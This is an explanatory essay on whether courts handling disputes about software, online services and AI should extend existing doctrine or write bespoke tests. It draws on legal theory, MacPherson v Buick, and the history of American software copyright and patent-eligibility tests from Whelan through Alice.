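# New Tests or Old Doctrine: How Courts Decide Disputes About Software, Online Services and AI

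## What can a court do when a dispute involves a technology the law has not met?

Courts regularly decide disputes about technologies that did not exist when the relevant law took shape. When a website owner sues a company that copies millions of the site's pages, or a family sues the maker of a chatbot, the judge has to rule for one side even if no statute or earlier decision mentions anything similar. Judges have taken two broad approaches. One is extension, which means placing the new technology in an existing legal category or reasoning by analogy from one. The other is a bespoke test, which a court writes for the technology itself or for the activity it makes possible, often as a list of considerations for later judges to weigh.

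Such hard cases are rarer than complaints about slow-moving law suggest. The law professors Crootof and Ard point out in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that most existing law fits most new technologies most of the time. Someone who invents an entirely new gadget must still obey commercial law when selling it and pay damages after injuring a neighbour with it.

Crootof and Ard describe two ways existing law can fit a new technology poorly. In a gap, it is unclear whether any existing law applies. In an overlap, two or more bodies of law plausibly apply and conflict. They borrow a classroom example from another law professor, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in which a legal system has one set of rules for houses and another for boats, and then someone invents the houseboat. A lawyer who calls this an overlap is inviting the judge to pick a set of rules, while one who calls it a gap is inviting new law.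 The houseboat fits either description, so litigants tend to choose the one that helps them. The "smart" speaker raises a similar problem today because it is partly an object and partly a continuing service. American sales law gives the buyer of an ordinary speaker an implied warranty that it will work, but it is unclear whether that warranty helps a buyer whose smart speaker the company has disabled remotely.

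Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the difficulties by the complaint that people make about the law. She finds four:

- New conduct may need special laws to restrict or encourage it.
- Existing law may be uncertain, as when lawyers could not tell whether software was a good or a service.
- A rule may cover too much or too little for its purpose. American courts once admitted business records as evidence only in their original form, which made little sense for computers that constantly overwrite their records, and many courts altered the rule.
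- The premise of a rule may have disappeared. Contract law has a special rule about when a posted acceptance takes effect, and it has little work to do when written messages arrive at once.

Judges routinely resolve legal uncertainty, and they sometimes fix a rule that fits a new technology badly, as the example of computer records shows. They can do much less when a technology needs special laws, since a court cannot set up a licensing agency.

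### Precedent and analogy

In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, court decisions are a source of law. A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law. It can oblige later judges to follow it even if they think it wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. Which judges it binds depends on the hierarchy of courts. A federal trial judge in California must follow the federal appeals court for that region, and both must follow the Supreme Court. A decision from another region or country is only persuasive authority, which a judge may adopt or ignore. Much of the early law on any technology comes from trial judges. Their rulings do not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a different case, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that the legal research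 company Alexi reproduces.

A later court can "distinguish" a binding precedent by pointing to a factual difference and making a narrower ruling that would leave the earlier result standing. Where no precedent covers the facts, lawyers argue from analogy, but analogies never bind the court. The strength of an analogy depends on the legal question. In the encyclopedia's example, a knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery.

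*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) shows how much the choice of analogy can affect the outcome. Aereo rented tiny antennas to subscribers and sent them broadcast television over the internet. Its lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which earlier decisions had allowed. The Supreme Court's majority compared it to cable television and ruled against Aereo. The dissenting justices thought it was closer to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. Crootof and Ard observe that each comparison highlighted part of the service and obscured the rest.

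### Rules, standards and lists of factors

Legal tests also differ in form. A rule attaches a fixed result to one or more triggering facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the judge or jury to apply a general aim to all the circumstances. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

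A multi-factor test is a standard with a list of factors. The judge decides which side the facts favour on each factor, and how strongly, and then reaches an overall view. No factor decides the case alone, and there is usually no formula for combining them, so two judges can agree about every factor and still disagree about who wins. But if appeals courts keep treating one factor as the most important, lawyers start to read the test almost as a rule.

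### Four choices, and one old case about a car

A court facing an unfamiliar technology can apply an existing legal category as it stands, reason by analogy from one, write a new test, or leave any change to the legislature. New York's highest court had all four options when it decided whether a car maker owed any duty to a driver who had not bought the car from it.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and had not tested it, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect. The general rule of the time was against MacPherson because a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its immediate buyer, a limit that lawyers call privity of contract. The leading authority was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English decision of 1842, which held that the injured driver of a mail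 coach could not sue the contractor who had promised the postmaster-general to keep the coach in repair. New York had an exception for things that put life in imminent danger, which began with a case about a dealer who sold a deadly poison labelled as extract of dandelion.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, who dissented, would have applied the existing category. He wrote that the car was moving at eight miles an hour and that a bad wheel on it was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage, whose maker owed no duty of care to people who had not bought from him. He thought that if the law was out of date, the legislature should change it.

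Cardozo's majority opinion in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) started from the exception. New York courts had already applied it to a painter's scaffold and a restaurant's coffee urn, neither of which is made to destroy. He drew a general rule from these cases. If a thing is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, the maker must make it carefully, whatever the contracts provide. The Buick easily met those conditions. It could do fifty miles an hour, it had three seats, and its first buyer was a dealer who meant to resell it. A year earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled for the manufacturer in a very similar case about a Cadillac wheel. That decision did not bind New York's courts, and Cardozo declined to follow it.

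It is hard to say whether Cardozo's 1916 decision extended an old rule or created a new test. He presented it as applying an old principle to new objects, yet it added a new formula to New York law. Crootof and Ard note in a footnote that common-law courts are supposed to apply existing rules, but when they extend a rule by analogy, they in effect make a new one for future cases. The four choices are therefore better seen as positions along a spectrum.

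The line between new tests and old doctrine also blurs when a court rejects the available analogies. In *Davis v. Davis*, a dispute between a divorced couple over frozen embryos, the trial judge in Tennessee treated the embryos as children. The state's supreme court refused to classify them as either persons or property and decided the case by balancing the parties' interests. Bennett Moses cites this as an example of a court finding neither analogy suitable. It is a clear example of a court departing from existing categories, but courts have long balanced interests to decide disputes.

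A doctrine is a settled body of rules, made or interpreted by judges, on one kind of dispute. An old doctrine does not have to be a crisp rule. Fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying of protected works, is a list of four factors that Congress wrote into the copyright statute in 1976, after more than a century of judges' decisions. A court that extends fair use to a new technology is applying both existing law and a multi-factor test. Whether a test is new is a separate question from whether it is a list, and one list's bad record is weak evidence against all new tests.

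American judges have more freedom to consider results when they develop judge-made law than when they apply an act of Congress. The federal disability statute, for instance, protected workers with a condition that "limits" a major life activity. Bennett Moses reports that the Supreme Court relied on the verb's present tense to exclude people who might become disabled in the future, which made it doubtful that workers with worrying genetic test results had any protection. A court developing its own doctrine could have reasoned that genetic discrimination is like disability discrimination, but the statute's wording made that difficult. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

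Extending existing doctrine has strong official support in England. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group with government backing, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. It concluded that established concepts such as negligence and product liability are largely adequate without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects judges to adapt those doctrines step by step and by analogy. This remains a forecast by lawyers, because few cases in the area have yet reached the courts, as 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes.

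### How far along was the lawsuit?

The weight of a ruling also depends on when in the lawsuit the judge made it. An American civil case can pass through five stages at which a court may say something about the law.

| Stage | What the court decides |
|---|---|
| Pleading | Whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a legal claim |
| Preliminary injunction | Whether to order or forbid something for now, partly on a forecast of who will win |
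| Summary judgment | Whether the evidence leaves any real dispute about important facts; if it does not, the judge decides without a trial |
| Trial | What happened, and who wins under the law as the judge explains it |
| Appeal | Whether the court below made a legal error |

A judge who lets a claim go forward at the pleading stage assumes that everything in the complaint is true, and the plaintiff may later fail to prove it. News reports often wrongly describe such a ruling as a finding that the company is liable. A preliminary injunction is also provisional, because the judge often works quickly from a thin record and can reach a different view after seeing the evidence. Many cases then settle, which leaves the early ruling as the only one. Even an appeals court's decision can lose all legal effect, as happened when the Supreme Court vacated the lower appeals ruling in *Camreta*, according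 to the Oregon Department of Justice's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case* (2011).

A plaintiff who wins at the pleading stage can only continue the case, but a loss there may end it for good and becomes a precedent if an appeals court agrees. *Winterbottom* was decided at that stage. Cardozo noted that the driver's complaint had relied on the contract and had not fairly raised a duty apart from it, yet judges were still citing the case against injured people more than seventy years later. MacPherson's claim, by contrast, reached the New York Court of Appeals after a jury verdict and a first appeal, so the judges knew what Buick had and had not done.

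### Two yardsticks

A result is predictable to the extent that a competent lawyer could have forecast it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "replicability" for a similar idea, that an outsider who knows the legal materials and the courts' habits can judge how likely each outcome is. Bennett Moses limits legal uncertainty to doubt about the consequences of known conduct, which excludes other sources of uncertainty in a lawsuit, such as unreliable witnesses. The law is uncertain to the extent that informed lawyers disagree about those consequences or there are strong arguments for more than one answer.

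Three things can serve as evidence: whether different courts reach the same result on similar facts, how often higher courts reverse, and how long a test lasts before judges abandon or rewrite it. All three need care. People seldom litigate a dispute whose answer is obvious, so decided cases make any test look less predictable than it is in daily use. The measures can also conflict. In 1915 a lawyer advising Buick would have found a federal appeals court on the company's side and Kentucky's highest court on the other, and could not have confidently predicted the result in New York, but the test from that case has lasted very well. A 2016 textbook quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases".

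A safety-relevant outcome is a ruling, or a consequence of one, that changes how carefully people design, test, monitor or use a system. The change can be for the worse, as when a company stops looking for problems because knowing about them would expose it to liability. A large damages award does not count by itself, since a company can pay it and carry on as before.

The weakest useful evidence that a court decision made products safer is a ruling that ties liability to a particular precaution. *MacPherson* is such a ruling. Buick had bought the defective wheel from a supplier whose previous 80,000 wheels had shown no such defect, but the court held that Buick could not sell the finished car without putting the parts through ordinary, simple tests. Company records showing that a manufacturer began testing because of the decision would be stronger evidence. A fall in injuries that other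 causes could not explain would be stronger still, but that is difficult to establish because regulators, insurers and bad publicity often push a company to improve safety at the same time.

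## Why might either approach be expected to work better?

Most of the relevant theory is older than today's AI, and some of it concerns a slightly different question. Economists of law have compared rules with standards, and judges and professors have argued about whether computers need law of their own. These arguments usually need some adapting before they apply to the choice between extending old doctrine and creating bespoke tests.

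### Counting the costs

Rules and standards differ in cost as well as timing. A rule costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply, so how often the law will apply is crucial in Kaplow's economic model.

For example, suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 to apply. Over *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 10 + 5*n*. The standard is therefore cheaper for up to 22 cases, and the rule is cheaper for 23 or more.

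| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 35 |
| 22 | 122 | 120 |
| 23 | 123 | 125 |
| 100 | 200 | 510 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,010 |

The model also includes the cost of legal advice, so a "case" can be a request for advice as well as a lawsuit. Hundreds of companies may already have paid for a lawyer's opinion on a question that has reached court only twice.

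A new technology often produces few disputes at first and many later, which suggests starting with a standard and replacing it with a rule. Whether this works better than writing a rule at the start depends on whether the technology lasts. Suppose a court applies the standard to ten cases and then writes the rule, which takes as much work as it would have at the start. If the technology catches on, the total is 50 higher than if the court had begun with the rule. If the technology disappears after those ten cases, the total is 50 lower. On these figures, waiting is better on average only if the technology is more likely to disappear than to last. The calculation leaves out what the court learns from the first ten cases, which could be a lot.

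Rapid change also favours the standard. If a court has to rewrite the rule every 20 cases, the rule costs an average of 6 per case, and the standard costs less however many disputes arise. The rule costs less in the long run only if it lasts for more than 25 cases between rewrites.

The model can be adapted to compare new tests with old doctrine, though it doesn't do so directly. Earlier courts have already done the work of writing an old doctrine. A new rule takes a lot of work to write but little to apply. A new multi-factor test takes work at both stages, because a court must first compose the list of factors and judges must then weigh them case by case. Judged on effort alone, it should do worse than an old rule, an old standard or, once disputes are common, a new rule. It can still be worth having if it leads to better decisions, for instance by drawing attention to facts that the old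 doctrine leaves out.

Kaplow distinguishes a law's complexity, such as the length of its list of conditions, from when the law gets its content. A rule with a dozen conditions can be more complex than a standard that consists of the word "reasonable".

### Scalia's objection to balancing

Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, attacked balancing in a 1989 lecture, *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*. He thought a judge who decides by weighing all the circumstances acts more like a finder of fact than someone declaring the law. The Supreme Court hears only a small share of cases, so it cannot keep lower courts consistent if every result depends on a fresh weighing. A clear rule also restrains the judge who writes it, because the judge will have to follow it when the next case has a less appealing winner. And it gives judges a rule they can point to when they must make an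 unpopular decision.

Scalia accepted that balancing would never disappear and expected to write some balancing opinions himself. He objected to the form of balancing tests, so his objection applies to old lists of factors, such as the one for fair use, as much as to new ones. The objection should matter most where appeals courts seldom revisit a subject and so give trial judges little guidance.

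A loose standard can also be useful for safety. The duty of reasonable care can give a company a legal reason to adopt a better precaution invented later, while a rule that requires one particular precaution does not. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Under a rule based on the industry's usual equipment, the owners would not have been liable. On the other hand, a small company is more likely to comply with a rule it can understand without hiring a lawyer.

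### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued at a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no such field. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), he recalled that Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, was proud that the school offered no course on "The Law of the Horse", because he thought courses should illuminate the entire law. People buy horses, race them and get kicked by them, but a student who collects all the cases about horses will understand less than one who studies contracts and torts. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computers. He added that lawyers' predictions about technology are usually wrong, which is a reason to be slow to change the law based on them.

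Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was at the conference, summed up the message to specialists as "Go home." His reply, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), argued that cyberspace could teach something general about regulation. Law, social norms, prices and physical surroundings all control behaviour, and online the surroundings consist of software that somebody can rewrite. Lessig's best-known example is the sale of pornography. A law against selling it to children works fairly well in a shop because the assistant can see that a customer is ten years old. Websites in the 1990s had no such way to tell, so the same law would achieve little online unless someone built a way to check ages.

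Easterbrook and Lessig were partly addressing different questions. Easterbrook opposed a separate body of law organised around a machine. Lessig showed that a familiar rule can depend on an unstated fact about the physical world, and may stop working when software makes that fact untrue. A judge could accept both points by keeping the old rule and asking who is best placed to change the software. But Lessig's argument does show that simply extending an old rule is risky when the fact it depended on no longer holds. It also explains why liability rulings might affect safety, since a company that has to pay for a harm may redesign the program that made it possible.

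### What an analogy needs

Cass Sunstein, another law professor, both defended and criticised analogy in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993). In his account, a judge starts with a decided case and notes what the new case has in common with it. The judge then looks for a principle that explains the earlier result and asks whether it covers the new facts. The outcome depends mostly on the principle, since any two things are alike in some way. In *Aereo*, the television case, judges could tell which of the rival comparisons mattered only if they had a view about why copyright law treats cable companies differently.

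Sunstein's defence of reasoning from decided cases is largely practical. Judges are busy and disagree about deep questions of political and moral theory, but they can often agree that one case is like another. He calls these incompletely theorized agreements. Starting from decided cases also makes it harder for judges to treat similar people differently.

The main weakness of reasoning by analogy is that judges who start from a bad precedent repeat its mistake, as they did for decades with *Winterbottom*, the mail-coach case. Analogy also directs judges' attention to past decisions, when it may be more useful to ask how people will respond to a ruling. A court writing a new test can ask that question openly, though it may have little evidence to answer it.

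### Dickinson's defence of general law

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general law of contract, property, fraud and negligence can deal with most harms from new technology. Courts decide disputes that have already happened, between opponents who both have reason to bring out the facts, whereas a legislature has to guess about the future. A legislature also lacks knowledge that is scattered among millions of people and relies on large companies for technical advice. The agencies that enforce its laws may do so selectively, and its statutes may outlast the conditions that prompted them.

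One of his examples is the passenger elevator. Courts applied the usual duty of reasonable care to people who built and ran elevators. Legislatures then added oddly specific laws, such as Minnesota's requirement for licensed attendants, which applied only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

The history of elevators supports old doctrine less than Dickinson's account suggests. One of his footnotes cites an 1895 Wisconsin decision that rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. The court declined to call elevators imminently dangerous because they were "in such universal use". Cardozo abandoned the same privity rule for cars in 1916. A lawyer could have predicted the Wisconsin result, but the rule gave manufacturers less reason to take care. Another footnote mentions statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, so builders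 at least knew what to install.

Dickinson's main target is legislation aimed at particular technologies, and his arguments apply unevenly to tests written by judges:

- **Selective enforcement** is mostly irrelevant when private parties bring the lawsuits.
- **Industry influence** is a smaller problem in court. A large company cannot lobby a judge, but it can settle the cases it expects to lose and so affect which disputes produce precedents.
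- **Lack of knowledge** is a problem for judges too. A judge who writes a test has studied one dispute closely, but the test will govern others that nobody has seen yet. Courts can usually correct a bad guess more easily than legislatures, because a later judge can distinguish the case and a higher court can overrule it.
- **Unequal treatment** carries over almost entirely. A test for websites alone may treat the same conduct differently depending on the tool. Dickinson makes this complaint about Section 230, which protects online services, but not offline businesses, from liability for what others say.

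He addresses judges directly but briefly. He wants them to apply existing rules to new situations without inventing a rule for each technology, and in a footnote he criticises both courts and legislatures that depart from settled doctrine.

His account of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking statute, shows that general wording also has risks. The act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. For many years appeals courts disagreed about whether those words covered an employee who merely broke an employer's computer policy, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they did not. Dickinson presents this as a failure of legislation, but the trouble came from a broad phrase that judges had to interpret, and general doctrines also require judges to interpret broad phrases.

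He also admits that some accidents involving AI are hard to decide under the old law. A driverless car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and investigators might be unable to trace the error to any design choice. Dickinson lists several ways a court could respond. It could leave the loss with the victim, impose liability without proof of carelessness, or presume carelessness from the type of accident. It could also adopt a formula from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AIs doing the same task.

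This long list of options shows that the law has ways to handle these cases. It also makes outcomes hard to predict, because the options would produce different winners after the same crash and the car's maker cannot know which option a court will choose. Diamantis's formula is also very close to a bespoke test.

### When two old doctrines cover the same thing

Extending old doctrine is even harder when more than one body of law applies. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) examines data used to develop AI, which falls under both copyright and privacy law. American copyright law is mainly meant to encourage people to create, while privacy law is meant to give individuals control over information about themselves. Solow-Niederman argues that the boundary between the two has blurred so much that companies can choose whichever description of data suits them.

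Her main example is OpenAI, which argues that training models on "publicly available internet materials" is fair use under copyright law. Calling the materials public also helps the company under US privacy law, which gives little protection to information already in the open. Yet when authors suing the company asked for one of its training datasets, OpenAI resisted, arguing in part that the dataset was proprietary. When news organisations sought records of ChatGPT conversations, it stressed its users' privacy.

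These positions are easier to reconcile than Solow-Niederman suggests. Every page in a collection may be public while the choice of pages is a trade secret, and private conversations with a chatbot are different data from pages on the web. The examples are better evidence that a company stresses privacy when doing so helps it than that it contradicts itself about the same material. The tactic also did not always work. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and refused to reconsider. Solow-Niederman replies that such arguments do harm even when courts reject them, because the public cannot tell beforehand which law will apply.

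She does not think blurred boundaries are always harmful. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, for example, built much of American privacy enforcement by combining two fields. For litigation, she proposes a presumption against switching, under which a party would need a good enough reason to take incompatible positions at different points in a lawsuit. Judges would be creating a new rule, but it would leave copyright and privacy law unchanged.

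A court could write a single test for training data that covers both creators' incentives and individuals' control. Companies would have less to gain from moving between doctrines. But judges would have to weigh two interests that have no common measure, the kind of weighing Scalia objected to.

### Predictions that the cases can test

The arguments lead to different expectations about what happens after a court rules, and some of them conflict.

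| Source of the argument | What the cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplow | Courts turn a list of factors into firmer rules as disputes multiply | Judges still weigh every factor afresh after hundreds of cases |
| Scalia | Courts disagree more under lists than under rules, especially where appeals courts seldom step in | Trial judges reach the same results from a list with little guidance |
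| Easterbrook and Dickinson | Tests written for one technology soon go out of date, and courts return to general doctrine | A bespoke test stays useful after the technology has changed |
| Lessig | Old doctrine works badly where software has removed a fact it relied on, and liability leads companies to change their software | Old doctrine works equally well there, or companies pay damages and leave the software alone |
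| Sunstein | Other courts follow an extension that explains the purpose of the old rule, while bare comparisons attract rival comparisons | Courts settle on a comparison that nobody has justified |
| Solow-Niederman | Companies gain by switching between overlapping doctrines | Judges regularly hold a company to its earlier description |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | A general duty of care leads companies to adopt precautions that no rule yet requires | Companies adopt new precautions only after a specific rule demands them |

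## How did tests written for software fare in copyright and patent law?

Software was one of the first technologies for which American judges wrote special tests. It fitted badly into intellectual property law because a program is both a written text and a working part of a machine. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the idea behind it, and the US statute also denies protection to any process, system or method of operation. A patent can cover a way of doing something, but only if it is new, not obvious and of a type that the law allows people to patent. Since the 1980s judges have written several tests to decide how much of a program each body of law protects, and they have abandoned most of them.

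### The dental laboratory's program

Elaine Whelan wrote a program that handled orders, invoices and accounts for a dental laboratory in Pennsylvania. Rand Jaslow, one of the laboratory's officers, later produced a program that did the same work on smaller computers. He used a different programming language and did not copy her code line by line, but his program's files and screens closely resembled hers, and five important routines worked almost identically. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copying a program's structure could infringe copyright, just as copying the plot of a novel can.

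The judges still had to separate the structure from the idea, which anyone may use. They held that the purpose of a useful work is its idea, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. The program's purpose was to help run a dental laboratory. Other programs could do that with a different structure, so the structure was expression and Whelan's company won. The court also reasoned that programmers put most of their work into structure and would have less reason to do that work if competitors could copy the result.

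The main criticism was that this test allowed each program only one idea. The Nimmer treatise on copyright, on which American judges often rely, objected that a program contains many ideas, since each routine has its own purpose. Under *Whelan*, the first company to write a payroll program might be able to claim the order in which it calculated pay, tax and pension deductions, if another order would also work. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, declined to follow *Whelan* in 1987. It thought the cotton market explained many of the similarities between two programs for cotton traders.

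### Altai's three steps

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, handled the differences between IBM's operating systems. Digital Law Online's *Abstraction, Filtration, Comparison* recounts that a former employee took ADAPTER's source code with him to a competitor, Altai, and copied from it to write about 30% of a new program, OSCAR 3.4. After Computer Associates sued, Altai had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts without access to the ADAPTER code and sold the result as OSCAR 3.5.

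The appeal over the rewritten version led to the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (1992). The Second Circuit, whose region includes New York, noted that the trial judge had awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4 and that Altai had dropped its appeal against that award. It agreed with the judge that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. It also rejected *Whelan*'s test and set out three steps for cases in which someone has copied a program without copying its exact code:

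1. Abstraction: the judge, usually with an expert's help, describes the original program at several levels, from the individual instructions up to the overall purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level the judge removes whatever copyright does not protect. This includes ideas, anything that efficiency dictates, anything that outside constraints such as the hardware dictate, and anything already in the public domain.
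3. Comparison: the judge asks whether the defendant copied a substantial part of what is left.

Take an invented program, Reminder, which a school library uses to chase overdue books. A competitor sells a program that does the same job.

| Level | What Reminder contains | Result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Getting overdue books back | Removed, because it is an idea |
| Main parts | One part reads the loan records, one finds late books and one sends messages | Removed, because any efficient program would divide the work this way |
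| Data format | Loan records in the layout that the library's catalogue software requires | Removed, because compatibility dictates it |
| Date routine | A free routine for counting days, which the author found in the public domain | Removed |
| Detailed organisation | Nine message routines in an elaborate arrangement that the task does not need | Kept |
| Code | The author's own instructions | Mostly kept |

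If the competitor's program shares Reminder's purpose, main parts, data format and date routine, but has new code and a single message routine, the two programs have nothing protected in common and the competitor wins. If the competitor copied the nine routines in their odd arrangement, the judge must decide how important they are to Reminder as a whole. Under *Whelan*, Reminder's author would have had a good chance of winning both cases, because a program organised differently could also send a library's reminders about overdue books.

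Real disputes are messier than this, mainly at the filtration step. Greenspun, a software developer, expects lawyers and experts to find plenty to argue about in the exclusion of "widely accepted programming practices." He thinks a layperson should be able to do the final comparison if the expert has done the earlier work properly.

In *Altai*, almost none of the code in OSCAR 3.5 matched ADAPTER's. The two programs provided similar lists of services, but the operating systems and other programs they worked with required those services. Their organisation charts were also similar, but the court thought the similarities were obvious to anyone who knew what the programs did.

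### How much of the test was new?

Most of the test came from older copyright law. The idea of abstraction came from *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), in which a playwright accused a film company of copying her comedy about a Jewish family and an Irish one. Judge Learned Hand wrote that any play can be described in more and more general terms until only its theme remains. At some point the description becomes too general for copyright to protect. Hand wrote of that point that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

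The filters were also old. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not stop others from using the system. Courts had also long refused to protect an idea that people can express in only one or a few ways, and stock scenes that a subject practically requires, such as a beer hall in a story about Germany in the 1930s. The Second Circuit adapted these rules to programs, treating hardware requirements and common programming practices like stock scenes. It took the method of successive filtering from the Nimmer treatise and also adopted the treatise's criticism of *Whelan*.

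Judges in copyright cases had usually asked whether an ordinary reader or listener would find two works similar. In *Altai*, the court made one clear change to this approach by letting experts help with the decision, because few ordinary readers can judge the similarity of two mainframe programs. The test therefore partly extends the older law and partly adds to it, and it is easier to defend as a way of organising old rules than as a new rule about software.

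Other courts could adopt the *Altai* test without giving up their own precedents, and many did. By the end of 1996 the Fifth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits had adopted the test or a close variant. In England, one High Court judge used *Altai*'s approach in 1993, but another, Robin Jacob, advised against it the following year because the British statute was different.

### Menu commands

The *Altai* test soon proved hard to apply to the parts of a program that users work with directly. Lotus 1-2-3, a popular spreadsheet, had 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", in more than 50 menus. Borland wrote its own code for a rival spreadsheet but copied the words and arrangement of Lotus's menus. Customers could therefore switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros, the short programs they had built from Lotus commands.

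In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), the First Circuit held that copyright did not protect Lotus's menus because they were a method of operation, like the buttons on a video recorder. The court thought the *Altai* test might be useful when someone had copied code indirectly. But Borland admitted copying the menus exactly, and the court thought that describing them at various levels of abstraction would only obscure whether copyright could cover menu commands at all. It answered that question from the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court split four to four, which left Borland's victory in place but set no national precedent.

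Judge Michael Boudin agreed with the result but was less sure of the reason. He said applying copyright law to programs was like doing a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces do not quite fit. His main concern was that protecting the menus would tie users to Lotus, even if a competitor built a better spreadsheet, because they had put time into learning the commands.

In *Mitel v. Iqtel* (1997), a case about command codes for telephone equipment, the Tenth Circuit disagreed with the First Circuit and refused to hold that a method of operation can never contain protected expression. It applied *Altai*'s filters, found that the codes were either too unoriginal or dictated by outside requirements, and ruled for the company that had copied them. In 2014 the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, used *Altai* to hold that copyright could protect programming interfaces that Google had copied from Oracle's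 Java. It reversed a trial judge who had called the interfaces a method of operation. The Supreme Court later decided the case on fair use without settling the circuits' disagreement.

So a company that wanted to copy a competitor's commands could expect to win in Boston, had to go through the filtration test in Denver, and might lose in the Federal Circuit. This inconsistency is a serious weakness in *Altai*'s record on predictability, because compatibility between programs is commercially important.

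### America's patent tests

The Second Circuit suggested in *Altai* that patents might suit software better than copyright, because inventors must show that their inventions are new and not obvious. But patent judges had at least as much trouble with software. The US statute allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. Judges have added exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, so that nobody can own the basic tools of science and commerce. An invention outside these exceptions is "eligible", though an examiner can still refuse it as old or obvious.

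*State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998) concerned a patent on a computer system for calculating the daily share values of mutual funds that pooled their investments. The Federal Circuit, which hears almost all patent appeals, held that the system was eligible for patent protection because it produced "a useful, concrete and tangible result", namely a share price. Almost any business calculation produces such a result, and applications for business-method patents rose several-fold over the next few years.

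The same court dropped that test in 2008, when it ruled on an application by Bernard Bilski and a colleague to patent a method of hedging against changes in energy prices. It required a process either to be tied to a particular machine or to transform an article into something different. In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed that hedging was an abstract idea that nobody could patent, but held that the machine-or-transformation test was only a useful clue to whether a process could be patented. Its only guidance on recognising an abstract idea was to compare the application with three of its earlier decisions.

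The next major case, *Alice v. CLS Bank*, concerned patents on using a computer as a middleman to check that both sides of a financial trade can pay before either is committed. Ten Federal Circuit judges heard it together in 2013, but no opinion explaining the law won a majority. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the patents invalid, using a two-step test it had introduced two years earlier in a case about medical testing. A judge first asks whether the patent is "directed to" an abstract idea or another exception. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept", something that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself. The Court found that using a trusted middleman was an old commercial practice and that an ordinary computer performing ordinary functions added nothing inventive. It again declined to define an abstract idea.

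To see the effect of these changes, suppose someone programs an ordinary computer to calculate a fund's daily share price by a new formula.

| Period | What a judge asked | Likely answer for the share-price program |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2008 (*State Street*) | Is there a useful, concrete and tangible result? | Eligible |
| 2008–2010 (machine or transformation) | Is the process tied to a particular machine, or does it transform an article? | Uncertain, because it was unclear whether an ordinary computer counted as a particular machine |
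| 2010–2014 (*Bilski*) | Is it an abstract idea, judging by earlier Supreme Court cases? | Probably ineligible |
| From 2014 (*Alice*) | Is it directed to an abstract idea and, if so, is there an inventive concept? | Almost certainly ineligible |

An inventor who applied for a patent in 1999 could have obtained it under one test and lost it under another well before its twenty-year term ended.

### What happened after Alice?

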